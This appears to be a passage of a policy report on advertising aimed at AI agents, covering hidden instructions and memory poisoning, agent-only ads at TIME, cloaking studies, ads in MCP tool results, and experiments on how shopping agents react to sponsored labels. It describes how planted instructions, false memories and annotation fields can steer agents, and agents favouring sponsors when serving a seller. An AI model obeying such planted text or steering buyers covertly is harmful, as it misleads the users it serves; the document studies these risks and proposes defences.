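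Labels may also fail once an agent has stored the text in memory. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested agents with a false claim that a person had administrator rights. The agents granted access about 80 per cent of the time, whether the claim had no source, came from a user or cited a forged authority. The software that summarised the agents' memories turned tentative remarks into flat statements and dropped the sources. A note that a recommendation came from the seller could disappear in the same way.

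Marking stored text as untrusted helps somewhat. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) added 360 false memories, all marked as untrusted, to an agent's store, where they made up 1.2 per cent of the total. The agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85 to 30 per cent, or 35 per cent of its original level. Ranking memories by source raised it to only 56 per cent of the original level. A content filter rejected none of the false memories, which contained no instructions.

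Prohibition therefore suits hidden instructions better than labelling does, and search companies have already chosen it. In 2024, Microsoft's search engine Bing banned prompt injection, which is text that tries to take control of a language model. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reported that offending sites could lose their ranking or disappear from the results. According to Search Engine Journal, Bing has since expanded the ban into a full section of its guidelines that also covers Copilot.

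Much of the text addressed to models is open and useful, such as documentation for coding agents, so a ban on all of it would go too far. Many sites publish a file called llms.txt, which anyone can read, to guide language models around the site. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found such a file on 1,144 of 6,648 popular domains. On about 70 sites, the file included instructions on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer to outside sources, or which of its products to recommend.

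To test whether these open directives work, the study gave six open-weight models 118 questions about 59 of the sites, with the directive either kept or removed. Keeping the directive modestly raised the share of answers that agreed with it, from 50 to 56.9 per cent. Telling the models to treat retrieved text as untrusted left the increase almost unchanged, at 6.7 points.

A workable ban would cover instructions that a seller hides from the user or passes off as the user's own. Instructions given openly are more like a seller's claims on its own website, and assistants could tell users about them, as the study recommends.

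### Which existing laws might apply

CSO Online's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) called the button technique "currently legal". That is too confident about American law, because the FTC could treat the button as deceptive. A person clicks it expecting a summary, and most people would probably want to know that it also tries to change their assistant's future advice. Because that person is the consumer, the FTC would not have to argue that a model is one. The case would resemble that of the encyclopedia sellers who posed as survey-takers to get into people's homes.

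The FTC can also act against unfair practices. *The Luring Test*, an FTC staff post from May 2023, explains that a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. People can hardly avoid an instruction they don't know about, and its benefits to them are hard to see. Substantial injury would be harder to prove, especially if the assistant ignored the instruction.

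The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is less certain to apply. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, discusses a working paper in which 23 AI experts raised the uncertainty over how such laws apply to generative AI platforms. They were concerned about the legal risk to researchers who test AI systems, but the same uncertainty would affect a case against a marketer. A company could also argue that it never accessed the assistant, because the user clicked to open it.

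### TIME's advertisements for agents

TIME magazine has tried advertising to machines more openly. In July 2026 it began putting ads in the text-only versions of its pages that it serves to AI agents, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. The first buyers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. The ads are questions and answers about the advertised brand, and TIME labels them as sponsored content although no policy requires it to.

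For *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) requested the same TIME web addresses while posing as different visitors. When Schmalbach posed as an AI crawler, TIME returned a list of inventions with an Ally Bank ad that began "Sponsored content. Supplied in partnership with Ally." Ordinary browsers received the page without the ad. In a test on another article, Google's search crawler received the same version as people.

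These ads are not instructions. Jonah Goodhart, head of Mobian, the firm that makes them, argues that a model "can weigh that information and use it or not". That is true only if the model can identify the text as an ad. Lane (2026) found in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* that the ads took up 41 to 70 per cent of the pages that carried them and were labelled only at the top. If retrieval software split a 20-kilobyte ad into ten equal passages, nine would contain the advertiser's claims with no label.

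Perplexity, which has a licensing deal with TIME, blocked TIME's ads served to AI agents and called them deceptive. It also warned that publishers who use such ads risk a lower trust score in its search index. Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* concluded that Perplexity objected to the practice, not the disclosure.

TIME's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, disagreed. In an interview for The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), he called the format "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler the information. He has a point about the label, which is clearer than anything in the paid articles in China. But TIME discloses the ad only to the machine, and a person who asks an assistant about banks cannot find the ad even by opening the cited page.

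Search companies call a related practice cloaking. Google defines it as showing different content to users and search engines to manipulate rankings and mislead users. TIME shows Google's search crawler the version people see, so it seems not to break that rule.

### How often websites treat agents differently

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, published in November 2026, measured how common such differences are. It started with the top 10,000 domains in a public popularity ranking and obtained valid comparisons for 4,705 sites, using the homepage and up to two other pages from each. It requested every page under 15 declared identities, including AI agents, search crawlers and an unknown bot, and compared the results with what Chrome received.

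Pages also change by themselves, for instance when headlines rotate. The study therefore fetched each page as Chrome before and after the other visits and subtracted the difference between those two copies:

Δ = min[δ(agent, Chrome₁), δ(agent, Chrome₂)] − δ(Chrome₁, Chrome₂)

δ measures the difference between two texts, from 0 when they contain the same five-word sequences to 1 when they share none. If the two Chrome copies differ by 0.10 and the agent's copy differs from the nearer one by 0.45, then Δ is 0.35, above the study's threshold of 0.05. A separate count was used to detect added text. A third Chrome visit at a random moment served as a control, and the method wrongly flagged that copy as altered on 0.9 per cent of sites.

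| Declared identity | Sites that refused it (%) | Sites that altered the page (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox browser | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Unknown bot | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude's page fetcher | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT's page fetcher | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| Google's search crawler | 21.6 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2 | 4.3 |

Most alterations had nothing to do with advertising, and many of the same sites also altered the page for the unknown bot. Of the 4,705 sites in the study, only four gave AI agents text that was addressed to machines and withheld from browsers. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one served an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, and the only advertiser-funded case, was a major news publisher whose agent pages carried a bank's sponsored copy, which matches the reports about TIME.

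Refusals were far more common, at about one in five, but that figure overstates how often a genuine agent is refused. The researchers only claimed to be ChatGPT or Claude, and sites have good reason to distrust such claims. When they used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, it retrieved 77 per cent.

Refusals can change answers considerably. The study had six models summarise pages and answer questions about them, and another model judged whether the answers differed in ways that mattered to a user. After a refusal, the models had only an error or block page to read. The rate of material differences was then 83 to 100 percentage points higher than when they read two Chrome copies of the same page.

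An agent looking for a chair might therefore miss a critical review because the review's site refused the agent, and rely more on the paid review. The effect could also be the reverse, since online shops refused AI fetchers more often than news sites did (29 versus 22 per cent).

Text written for machines also often fails to reach the user. *When Bots Browse* paired ad formats with ten agents, and in 87.6 per cent of the pairings the ad never appeared in the agent's answer. Three formats that put information in a page's code, where visitors do not see it, did appear in the answers of five agents.

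Secret advertising to agents thus seems to be a small problem so far, though a count of sites may understate it because a single large publisher can supply many answers. The Media Copilot reports that a second company, Oasy, is developing agent ads as a product for every publisher.

### What an enforcer can see

An investigator using an ordinary browser can find most text aimed at models. Of 77 sites whose pages for AI visitors contained wording typical of such text, 76 gave browsers the same text. Anyone who inspects a button's link can also see a request hidden in it. But an investigator who visited TIME with a browser would not have found the Ally Bank ad.

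To find such ads, an enforcer has to request pages as an agent and compare them with the human version. The cloaking study's main sweep took only about two hours on one computer. However, sites can also screen visitors by their software and network address. Schmalbach reported that TIME blocked two of OpenAI's crawlers. Lane got the same result at first, but received the pages, including the ads, after switching to a different program. A site could also show an ad only to agents whose identity it had verified, so an outsider imitating an agent would never receive it.

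The advertiser's and publisher's records could provide better evidence. Mobian gives each ad a new tracking number every time an agent requests the page, and it produces a PDF of the ad for people to review and the client to approve. An agency with the power to demand documents could learn what the bank paid for and, if Mobian keeps its logs, when TIME served the ad to an agent.

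## Advertisements inside the results of tools that agents call

Besides reading web pages, agents get information by calling outside tools, such as a shop's product search or a flight finder. Some of the companies behind these tools put ads in the results.

### How an ad gets into a tool result

MCP, the common standard for tool calls, connects a server to a client. The server offers one or more tools, and the client, which is part of the assistant's software, connects the model to them. A server can run at a web address, called an endpoint, or as a package on the user's computer.

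Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tools, sets out the exchange. The client first asks the server for a list of its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it accepts. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, for example "office chair" and a maximum price of $400. The client sends this call to the server and passes the result to the model, which writes the answer. In the simplest case, the result is a single block of text:

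```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "1. Model 5, $379 [Sponsored]\n2. Model B, $349\n3. Model C, $395"
    }
  ]
}
```

The label is one word in the data the buyer asked for, and the AI model might call the Model 5 the best choice under $400 without mentioning the label. The standard recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call. That lets the buyer stop the search, but it doesn't show the buyer whether the results contain ads.

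Several companies now sell ads in tool results. Lulu Ads, an ad network for tool makers, adds a "sponsored" field to a tool's result, containing the label "Sponsored", a line of text and a link. The tool maker gets 70 per cent of the revenue when a click leads to an action that the advertiser pays for. The field contains no instruction to show the ad, so the model may or may not mention it. Lulu says it leaves out such instructions because some registries remove servers that send them to models.

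Lulu also ran small tests with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. When the ad came with complete tool results, the model mentioned it neutrally in all three runs. When the ad's text arrived alone, the model warned the user of a suspected prompt injection in all three runs. This is weak evidence, since the tests were few and Lulu has a stake in the results, but it suggests that the surrounding text can affect whether and how a model mentions an ad.

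Mirakl's *Retail media meets agentic commerce* describes a more open arrangement, in which a shopping agent calls a tool named "Get Sponsored Products". The model can infer from the name that every product in the result is an ad.

### How common these ads are

In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef and colleagues searched public MCP servers for ads in November 2026. They collected server addresses from ad networks, software registries, MCP directories, configuration files on GitHub and public security certificate logs, which reveal web addresses containing "mcp". Of the 332,130 endpoints they found, 101,363 answered without a login and listed their tools.

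Calling an unfamiliar tool can have side effects, such as changing someone's data. The researchers therefore called only tools that appeared to be read-only, judging by the server's own declaration or a verb in the tool's name. A language model wrote a suitable query for each. They called 355,460 tools and got usable results from 214,186 of them, on 79,892 servers. They also read the code of 122,656 packages without running it.

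Software then flagged possible ads by their wording and links, and language models checked the flagged items against a written definition. An item counted as an ad only if there was evidence of a paid relationship, such as a sponsored label or an affiliate link, which contains a code that earns a commission for whoever placed the link.

The researchers found evidence of ads on 579 servers, or 0.57 per cent of the open endpoints. They confirmed ads in the results of 226 servers, or only 0.22 per cent of the open endpoints. The descriptions of 495 servers mentioned ads, and 142 servers were in both groups. Extrapolating from samples to servers they had not checked, the researchers estimated that 0.56 per cent of a slightly smaller group return ads. Only 52 packages, or 0.04 per cent, added ads to their results.

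Ads in tool results thus seem rare, but the count gives a little-used server the same weight as a popular shopping tool. It also leaves out 159,724 endpoints that required a login, which may include many commercial services.

Platform rules may help keep the number of these ads low. Anthropic does not allow software that serves ads, sponsored content or paid product placements into its directories without its written permission. In the forum thread *in chatgpt apps SDK, is it possible to add google ads*, a developer quotes OpenAI's support staff as saying that apps inside ChatGPT cannot show ads. But users can bypass the directories by connecting to a server by its address. Lulu reports that its ads have appeared in both Claude and ChatGPT.

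### Who inserts the ads, and what they disclose

Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 ad networks aimed at agents, but 107 of these place ads only in chat apps and similar software, not in tool results. Only ten servers mentioned any of the networks in their descriptions. Of the 226 servers that returned ads, 116 had ads inserted by the tool maker and four had ads from an ad feed or third-party content. The researchers could not determine the source for the other 106. Tool makers may account for a smaller share than these counts suggest, because the ads they insert are the easiest to trace.

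Of the ads the researchers counted, most (2,954) were affiliate links and 197 were sponsored placements. A tool can add a commission code to a product it would have listed anyway, whereas a sponsored placement can change which products appear and in what order. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, a notice can remedy the problem only for affiliate links.

The researchers checked 6,499 ads for five kinds of information, based on European and American disclosure rules.

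| Information | Ads that included it (%) | Example for the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0 | The chair's maker |
| Commercial relationship | 28.7 | The tool earns a commission |
| Explicit sponsored label | 9.3 | "Sponsored" |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5 | A separate list of paid chairs |
| Reason for selection | 5.5 | The buyer asked about office chairs |

No ad included all five, and 42.2 per cent included none. The 9.3 per cent figure slightly understates disclosure for affiliate links, for which a notice about commission is more informative than the word "sponsored". But more than 70 per cent of the ads did not explain the commercial relationship either. The true rate of disclosure is probably lower, because the researchers could recognise an ad only by a visible trace. If the chair maker had paid a flat fee for first place and the tool had returned an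 ordinary link with no label, the researchers would have counted the chair as an unpaid result.

Tools changed their ads to suit the query but did not change whether they disclosed them. The researchers asked 171 tools about two topics each, first in plain form and then with more specific wording, such as "buy office chair online". They repeated the queries in five rounds and measured the overlap between the sets of ads on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). Repeating the same query gave an average overlap of 0.94. Changing only the intent of the query lowered the overlap by 0.40, and changing the topic lowered it by 0.42. All 125 tools that the researchers examined for consistency either always disclosed their ads or never did, so an enforcer could check a tool's labelling with only a few queries.

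For 64.9 per cent of the links, the web address also did not show the destination. The most common type went through a redirect on the tool maker's own site, with an address like `operator.com/go/abc123`. An agent has to open such a link to learn which shop it leads to, and opening it may register a click. The researchers did not open any of the links, to avoid billing advertisers.

Ordinary ad blocking would not help much. EasyList, a list of advertising addresses that browser ad blockers use, matched only 4.5 per cent of the links. Blocking the tool maker's own address would also block the tool's ordinary content.

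### A record for each paid item

Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that a labelling standard for ad networks alone would reach few servers, and that the label should be part of MCP because every server uses it. The annotation they propose for each paid item would go in the part of the result that holds data in named fields. For the chair, it might look like this, with illustrative field names:

```json
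{
  "name": "Model 5 office chair",
  "price_usd": 379,
  "url": "https://tool.example.com/go/abc123",
  "ad": {
    "sponsored": true,
    "advertiser": "Example Chairs",
    "relationship": "Paid for first position",
    "selection_reason": "Search for office chairs under $400",
    "destination": "https://chairs.example.com/model-5"
  }
}
```

The client keeps this record while the model writes its answer. If the answer calls the Model 5 the best choice under $400, the client can print "Ad: Example Chairs paid for first position" beside the recommendation. The user then learns of the payment even if the answer doesn't mention it. Before the agent buys the chair, the client can show the same notice on the approval screen, along with the shop's real address.

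The client has to work out which item the answer refers to. This is simple if the assistant displays product cards built from the tool's results, but harder if the model writes about "a well-padded chair for $379", or if the paid chair influenced the comparison but does not appear in the answer. In those cases the client could show a general notice that one of the results was an ad, but the buyer would not know which recommendation to doubt.

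Lulu's software can already display ads separately from the model's text. It shows a sponsored card in its own small frame inside a Claude or ChatGPT conversation, with a label that the tool maker cannot remove, but only if the tool maker has installed the software. Under the annotation proposal, the assistant's operator would control the display but would still rely on the tool maker to declare the ad.

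The annotation may not reach the model, because clients differ in whether they pass on a result's named fields, its text, or both. *Structured Content vs Content* (2026) examined the code of 19 open-source clients and found that ten never pass the named fields to the model, four pass on the fields and drop the text, and five can pass on both. In the first ten, a label placed only in the named fields could be shown to the user while the model ranked the chair as if nobody had paid. In the next four, the model would miss a label placed only in the text. According to tests reported in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, the desktop apps for Claude and ChatGPT also prioritize the named fields. A tool maker should therefore put the label in both places, and the MCP standard already recommends repeating the named fields as text.

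Many servers would have to change first. The server half of *Structured Content vs Content* found that only three of 22 popular servers send named fields. Tool makers also can't add new fields wherever they like. According to Skybridge, a toolkit for building MCP servers, a field the tool has not declared in advance would fail validation, so its Lulu adapter puts the ad in a separate metadata area. A common annotation would need a place that MCP reserves for it.

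The Model Context Protocol's optional annotations are a precedent for labeling ads in tool results. They mark content as intended for the user, the model or both, and clients can use them to decide what to display. However, each annotation covers a whole block of content, so if a tool lists ten chairs in one block, an annotation of this kind could not show which of them is an ad.

### Advertising data in pages built for agents

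The chair maker hasn't paid the search tool that returns the paid chair review, so the tool has no payment to declare. The disclosure would have to come with the page. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites offer agents a separate version of each page in a new format, Agent Text Markup Language (ATML). This version would contain the text without its visual layout, plus fields for who wrote it, what sources it draws on and how agents may use it.

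Bandara and colleagues propose an advertising plan to replace the income that publishers lose when agents, rather than people, read their pages. The publisher would include structured advertising data with the article, and the agent would pass it to the assistant. The assistant would show the user the ad at a suitable moment, and the publisher would be owed payment once the user had seen it. They call the plan a preliminary sketch.

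Both proposals send advertising data along with content. The MCP annotation discloses a payment behind an item that the model may recommend, whereas the agent-first scheme delivers an extra ad to the user. This scheme could place a labelled chair ad below the assistant's answer while the answer relied on an unlabelled paid review.

Another ATML field, "commissioned-by", is more useful for the paid review. Bandara and colleagues mainly want it to show that a person or organisation ordered AI-written content and takes responsibility for it. A review site could also use it to name the chair maker, which the schema.org type for paid articles does not require. But the buyer would see that name only if the assistant showed it, and Bandara and colleagues' advertising scheme covers only the separate ads.

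### What tool makers and operators stand to gain

Tool makers have little commercial reason to label their ads if agents then choose those items less often. A complete ban can weaken that incentive further. Under Anthropic's directory policy, accurately labelling an ad would be evidence that the tool had broken the rules, while an unmarked affiliate link might escape notice. To encourage honest labels, a directory would have to accept labelled ads and remove tools that concealed them, much as Google does with paid links.

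Operators have a better reason to display the annotations. A short notice takes up little space, does not reduce their income and supports their promise that advertisers cannot buy their answers. An operator could also filter out every annotated item, as Perplexity did with TIME's ads. That would suit buyers who want no advertising, but it would give tool makers another reason to omit the annotation.

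The agent-first scheme places a heavier burden on operators, because they must show ads that compete with their own. Bandara and colleagues also expect users to prefer assistants that leave such ads out. They suggest that publishers could share the revenue with operators, or that regulators could require operators to carry the ads, much like television's "must-carry" rules. Revenue sharing would require many separate agreements. It would also give operators a financial interest in which pages their assistants retrieve, a new conflict of interest for the assistants to disclose.

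### False and missing annotations

Neither format ensures that a declaration is true. Under the MCP standard, clients should not trust a server's description of how its tools behave unless they trust the server. The same caution makes sense for a server's declarations about its ads.

Pouryousef and colleagues suggest comparing declarations with links. The client or a directory can then flag a result that has a commission code in its link but no ad annotation. In their data, 41.7 per cent of the ad links had such a code. Redirects through the tool maker's own site made up 41.0 per cent, but they are weaker evidence because a site might use them only to count clicks.

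This comparison works best for commissions, which may not have affected the ranking. It would not reveal a flat fee paid for first place, which does affect the ranking, because the fee does not appear in the link. To find such fees, an investigator would need the tool maker's contracts or payment records.

Bandara and colleagues propose digital signatures for the declarations on web pages. A signature shows which publisher made a declaration and whether anyone has altered it since. They acknowledge that a publisher can still sign a false declaration, but others can then trace it to that publisher and stop trusting its signatures. A regulator could also use the signed declaration as evidence.

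A tool maker might also label an unpaid item as an ad, for example to make agents avoid a rival's chair. An annotation that names the advertiser makes this easier to expose than a bare "Sponsored" label does, because the named rival can deny having paid.

An advertiser could also misuse the text fields, for example by writing an instruction to the model in the field for the selection reason. The Model Context Protocol already advises clients to validate tool results before passing them to a model. For an ad annotation, a client could give the model only the sponsored flag and the advertiser's name, and show the remaining text to the user.

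## How shopping agents react to a sponsored label

A shop or tool maker that labels its paid products takes a commercial risk, because an agent that reads the label may choose something else. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that agents in a simulated shop were somewhat less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag, and far more likely to choose one with the shop's own "Overall Pick" badge.

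### The simulated shop

The shop, called ACES, shows a single page of search results with eight products in two rows of four. Allouah and colleagues took the products from Amazon listings in eight categories, including office lamps, toothpaste and washing machines. On each visit, the agent took a screenshot of the page and a model picked one product to buy. In the prompt, the researchers told the model it was a personal shopping assistant for someone with no particular requirements and should judge what would suit a typical person.

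The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. In each version, they shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining". Better products were no more likely than worse ones to carry a tag, so a consistent difference in how often agents chose tagged products had to come from the tag itself.

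To separate the effects, they fitted a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choice among several options:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

P(j) is the chance that the agent picks product j, and the sum runs over all eight products. U_j adds up the effects of the product's position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. A tag with an effect of β multiplies the odds of selection by exp(β). For GPT-4.1, the effect of "Sponsored" was −0.248, which multiplies the odds by 0.78. A product with a 10 per cent chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. The tag lowers the odds to 0.087, a chance of 8.0 per cent.

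The table gives results for a product that would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance of selection. The last row is calculated from the estimated effects of the tag and of price.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
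| Price cut needed to offset "Sponsored" | 8% | 14% | 11% |

The penalty for the label is modest, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it is also uncertain: the 95 per cent interval runs from almost nothing to about two percentage points. For all three models, an extra tenth of a star more than offsets the penalty. A better description may also offset it. When Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, although three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference.

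The "Overall Pick" badge had a much larger effect on the agents than the "Sponsored" label, even though the shop that awards such a badge also has a stake in the sale. If an agent treats the badge as independent advice, the shop can steer it without selling an ad. Qiu and Mei distinguish a platform's favouring of its own products from paid advertising, and they see antitrust enforcement, not disclosure, as the remedy for that favouring. Buyers have some defence, since the badge's advantage shrank substantially when the researchers told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price.

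Allouah and colleagues repeated the test with a plain list of product data and no images, and the agents still penalised "Sponsored" and rewarded "Overall Pick". In that format, the label is a data field such as `"sponsored": true`, much like the annotation that Pouryousef and colleagues propose for tool results. A tool maker who adopted the annotation could therefore expect to lose some sales to tool makers who didn't.

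### Placement and newer models

Sellers who buy a sponsored slot usually get a better position along with the label. *CAVEAT* (2026), which studies agents in shops whose interests conflict with the buyer's, puts the platform's preferred products in labelled slots near the top of its test shop's results. Allouah and colleagues stress that their estimates compare products in the same position, so the estimates do not show that sponsored slots are bad for sellers.

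The estimates suggest that the slot is often worth buying. Suppose a product in the bottom row has a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, and the other products' scores stay the same. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving it to the top row would raise that chance to about 27 per cent without the sponsored label and 25 per cent with it. With GPT-4.1, the figures would be 24 and 20 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they would be only 13.5 and 10.8 per cent, so the label would cancel most of the benefit.

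Position may matter less to agents that reason for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. The models were still less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, though the drop was smaller than among people. If longer reasoning reduces the value of position but not the penalty agents apply to the sponsored label, labelled slots will become a worse purchase for advertisers.

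The three models in the table are from 2025, and newer models have replaced them all. The same team has since tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which are no longer the latest models either. In a poster also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report that, as with the earlier models, a sponsored tag makes selection less likely and promotion by the platform makes it significantly more likely.

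The direction of the effect has thus held across two generations of models, but the figures may not carry over from one model to the next. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. A seller who had measured the penalty for a label on the preview would have had to measure it again.

Data on human shoppers are a poor substitute for tests on agents. MIT Media Lab's ABxLab project varied prices, ratings and persuasive nudges in more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 agents, and found that the agents were far more sensitive to them than people were. Many people also fail to notice advertising labels, whereas a "sponsored" field sent to an agent is always in its input.

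### What a seller's own claims are worth

A seller who expects a penalty for a labelled ad can spend the money on other kinds of persuasion. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) put a price on several of these, though not on the "Sponsored" label. Their results show how much credit agents give to the claims an unlabelled paid article might make.

In their test, a model saw two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and recommended one. The researchers added a sentence to one product's description and raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 per cent above the other's. They alternated which product got the sentence and which came first. The sentence's price-equivalent (PE) is the smallest premium at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time:

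PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ 1/2 }

Here g is the premium and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the sentence. The table gives results for headphones as a percentage of the base price.

| Sentence added to the description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
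| The #1 best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0.0 |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the experts' recommendation affects GPT-4o's choice about as much as a $26 price difference. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product at least 95 per cent of the time under six different conditions, so a test at equal prices would have missed that the effects of those conditions were equivalent to price differences of anywhere from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent.

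The figures also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. When two products were otherwise identical, Claude Sonnet chose one that cost 10 per cent more in only 1 per cent of trials, so a persuasive sentence could offset only a small price increase. Its 1.6 per cent doesn't mean that expert recommendations have no effect on it, because the experts' recommendation still made it more likely to choose a product when prices were equal.

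In the test, Buecheler and colleagues stipulated that every sentence was true of the product. A real seller can pay for a recommendation or make it up, and an agent that sees only the sentence will have trouble detecting either. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) attached false cues to options slightly worse than the best one, in tasks that included online shopping, and found that even highly capable agents remained susceptible to them. An unlabelled endorsement can thus lead an agent to a worse product, which is a more serious failure than being swayed between two matched pairs of headphones.

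### Reconciling the results

"Overall Pick" was worth a price rise of 65 to 138 per cent in the simulated shop, while an expert recommendation was worth at most about 20 per cent on the headphones. Part of the gap may come from the source, since the shop awards the badge and the seller writes the recommendation. The experiments also differ in design. A small price difference matters more between two products that are identical apart from one sentence than among eight lamps with different features. The price cuts of 8 to 14 per cent that would offset "Sponsored" can therefore be compared with the value of "Overall Pick", but not with the headphone figures.

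Scarcity claims had little or no positive effect in either experiment. In the simulated shop, the effect of "Only X Remaining" was slightly negative or too small to distinguish from zero. In the headphones experiment, GPT-4o preferred the product with few left in stock when prices were equal, but switched to an alternative that was about 2 per cent cheaper. Claude Sonnet avoided the low-stock product even at equal prices.

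Findings differ more on whether agents penalise sponsored products at all, and the answer seems to depend on whom the agent works for. In the simulated shop, the prompt made the model the buyer's assistant. *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), by Wadi and Ma, varied the party the agent served, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). Wadi and Ma's full title, as listed in *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), includes their conclusion that "role assignment induces sponsorship bias".

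The two findings are compatible because a model's response to an ad can depend on whom it is acting for. The same model might mark down a chair labelled as sponsored when it acts for a buyer, but recommend the chair when it acts for a shop that earns money from it or when an operator has told it to promote the sponsor. The buyer normally doesn't see the assistant's instructions, and so would not know which kind of assistant had given the advice.

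### Whether the discount is justified

Allouah and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the agents were right to penalise the label. Because the researchers assigned it at random, it carried no information about quality, and an agent that ignored it would have chosen just as well. But the agents had no way of knowing that. In a real shop, the label deserves a discount if sponsored products tend to be worse:

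odds with label = odds without it × P(label | best) / P(label | not best)

Suppose an agent picks each product with a probability equal to its chance of being the best on the page. GPT-4.1's multiplier of 0.78 would then be correct if the best products carried the label only 78 per cent as often as the others, after controlling for price, ratings and reviews, which the agent can already see. A shop could test this on its own records, for instance by comparing return rates for sponsored and unsponsored chairs with the same price and rating.

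Economic theory gives some reason to expect the opposite result. In the model in *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026), a seller's profit is

[(1 − τ)p − c]D − z

where τ is the platform's commission, p the price, c the cost of each unit, D the number of units sold and z the spending on advertising. Advertising pays when the profit on the extra sales is greater than z. A chair that most viewers like turns more of its extra views into sales, so its maker can afford to advertise more. In this model, high-quality sellers advertise at least as much as low-quality ones.

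That result concerns quality, but buyers also care about price. In the same model, a platform can earn more when purchases shift towards expensive products, so a sponsored chair might be better than average and still be poor value. The argument is also weaker if the agent can't tell a good chair from a bad one, because the maker of a bad chair with a wide profit margin could then gain just as much from advertising.

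The harm to buyers is hard to measure. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* summarises an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot got many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. When participants could keep the book or take $1 instead, however, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the result does not show whether products that companies pay to promote are worse, but it suggests that steering buyers towards a sponsor's product doesn't always leave them noticeably worse off.

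Models also show signs of reacting to wording out of habit. GPT-4o would accept a premium of about 22 per cent for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over headphones that 1 out of 10 buyers returns, although the two statements are equivalent. A model might mark down "Sponsored" in a similar way, because of how people write about advertising rather than anything it has inferred about the product. But the reaction can depend on whether the wording fits the product. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from "audio experts" was worth only 1.9 per cent, while one from experts in the right field was worth 21.6 per cent.

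A more defensible rule would be to judge a paid product on its merits and give it no credit for its position. Google treats marked paid links much this way. The agents in the simulated shop instead gave products a bonus for being in the top row and a penalty for the sponsored label. The penalty cancelled 11 per cent of the bonus for Claude Sonnet 4, 24 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 76 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so all three would still have favoured a chair whose maker had bought a place in the top row.

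Agents have more reason to give less weight to a paid review than to a paid listing, because paying for a review makes its praise less informative, while paying for a place on the page reveals little about the product. None of these experiments put a sponsored label on a review, so they can't show whether agents give paid praise a sensible amount of weight.

A buyer may also want to avoid advertising regardless of quality. An agent should respect that wish, which may be easy to do. MIT Media Lab reports that user preferences such as a tight budget acted almost like hard rules on agents' choices. Agents might follow an instruction to skip sponsored products just as strictly, and the buyer would then never hear about a sponsored chair that was clearly the best.

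### The incentive to hide a payment

Even a modest penalty gives sellers a reason to avoid the label. Suppose that 10,000 agents visit a page, and that a label cuts the share who choose a certain chair cushion from 20 to 15 per cent. The seller makes $10 on each cushion. These figures are illustrative. The label costs the seller 500 sales, or $5,000, so hiding it pays unless the expected penalty is larger:

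q × F > V × (s₀ − s₁) × m

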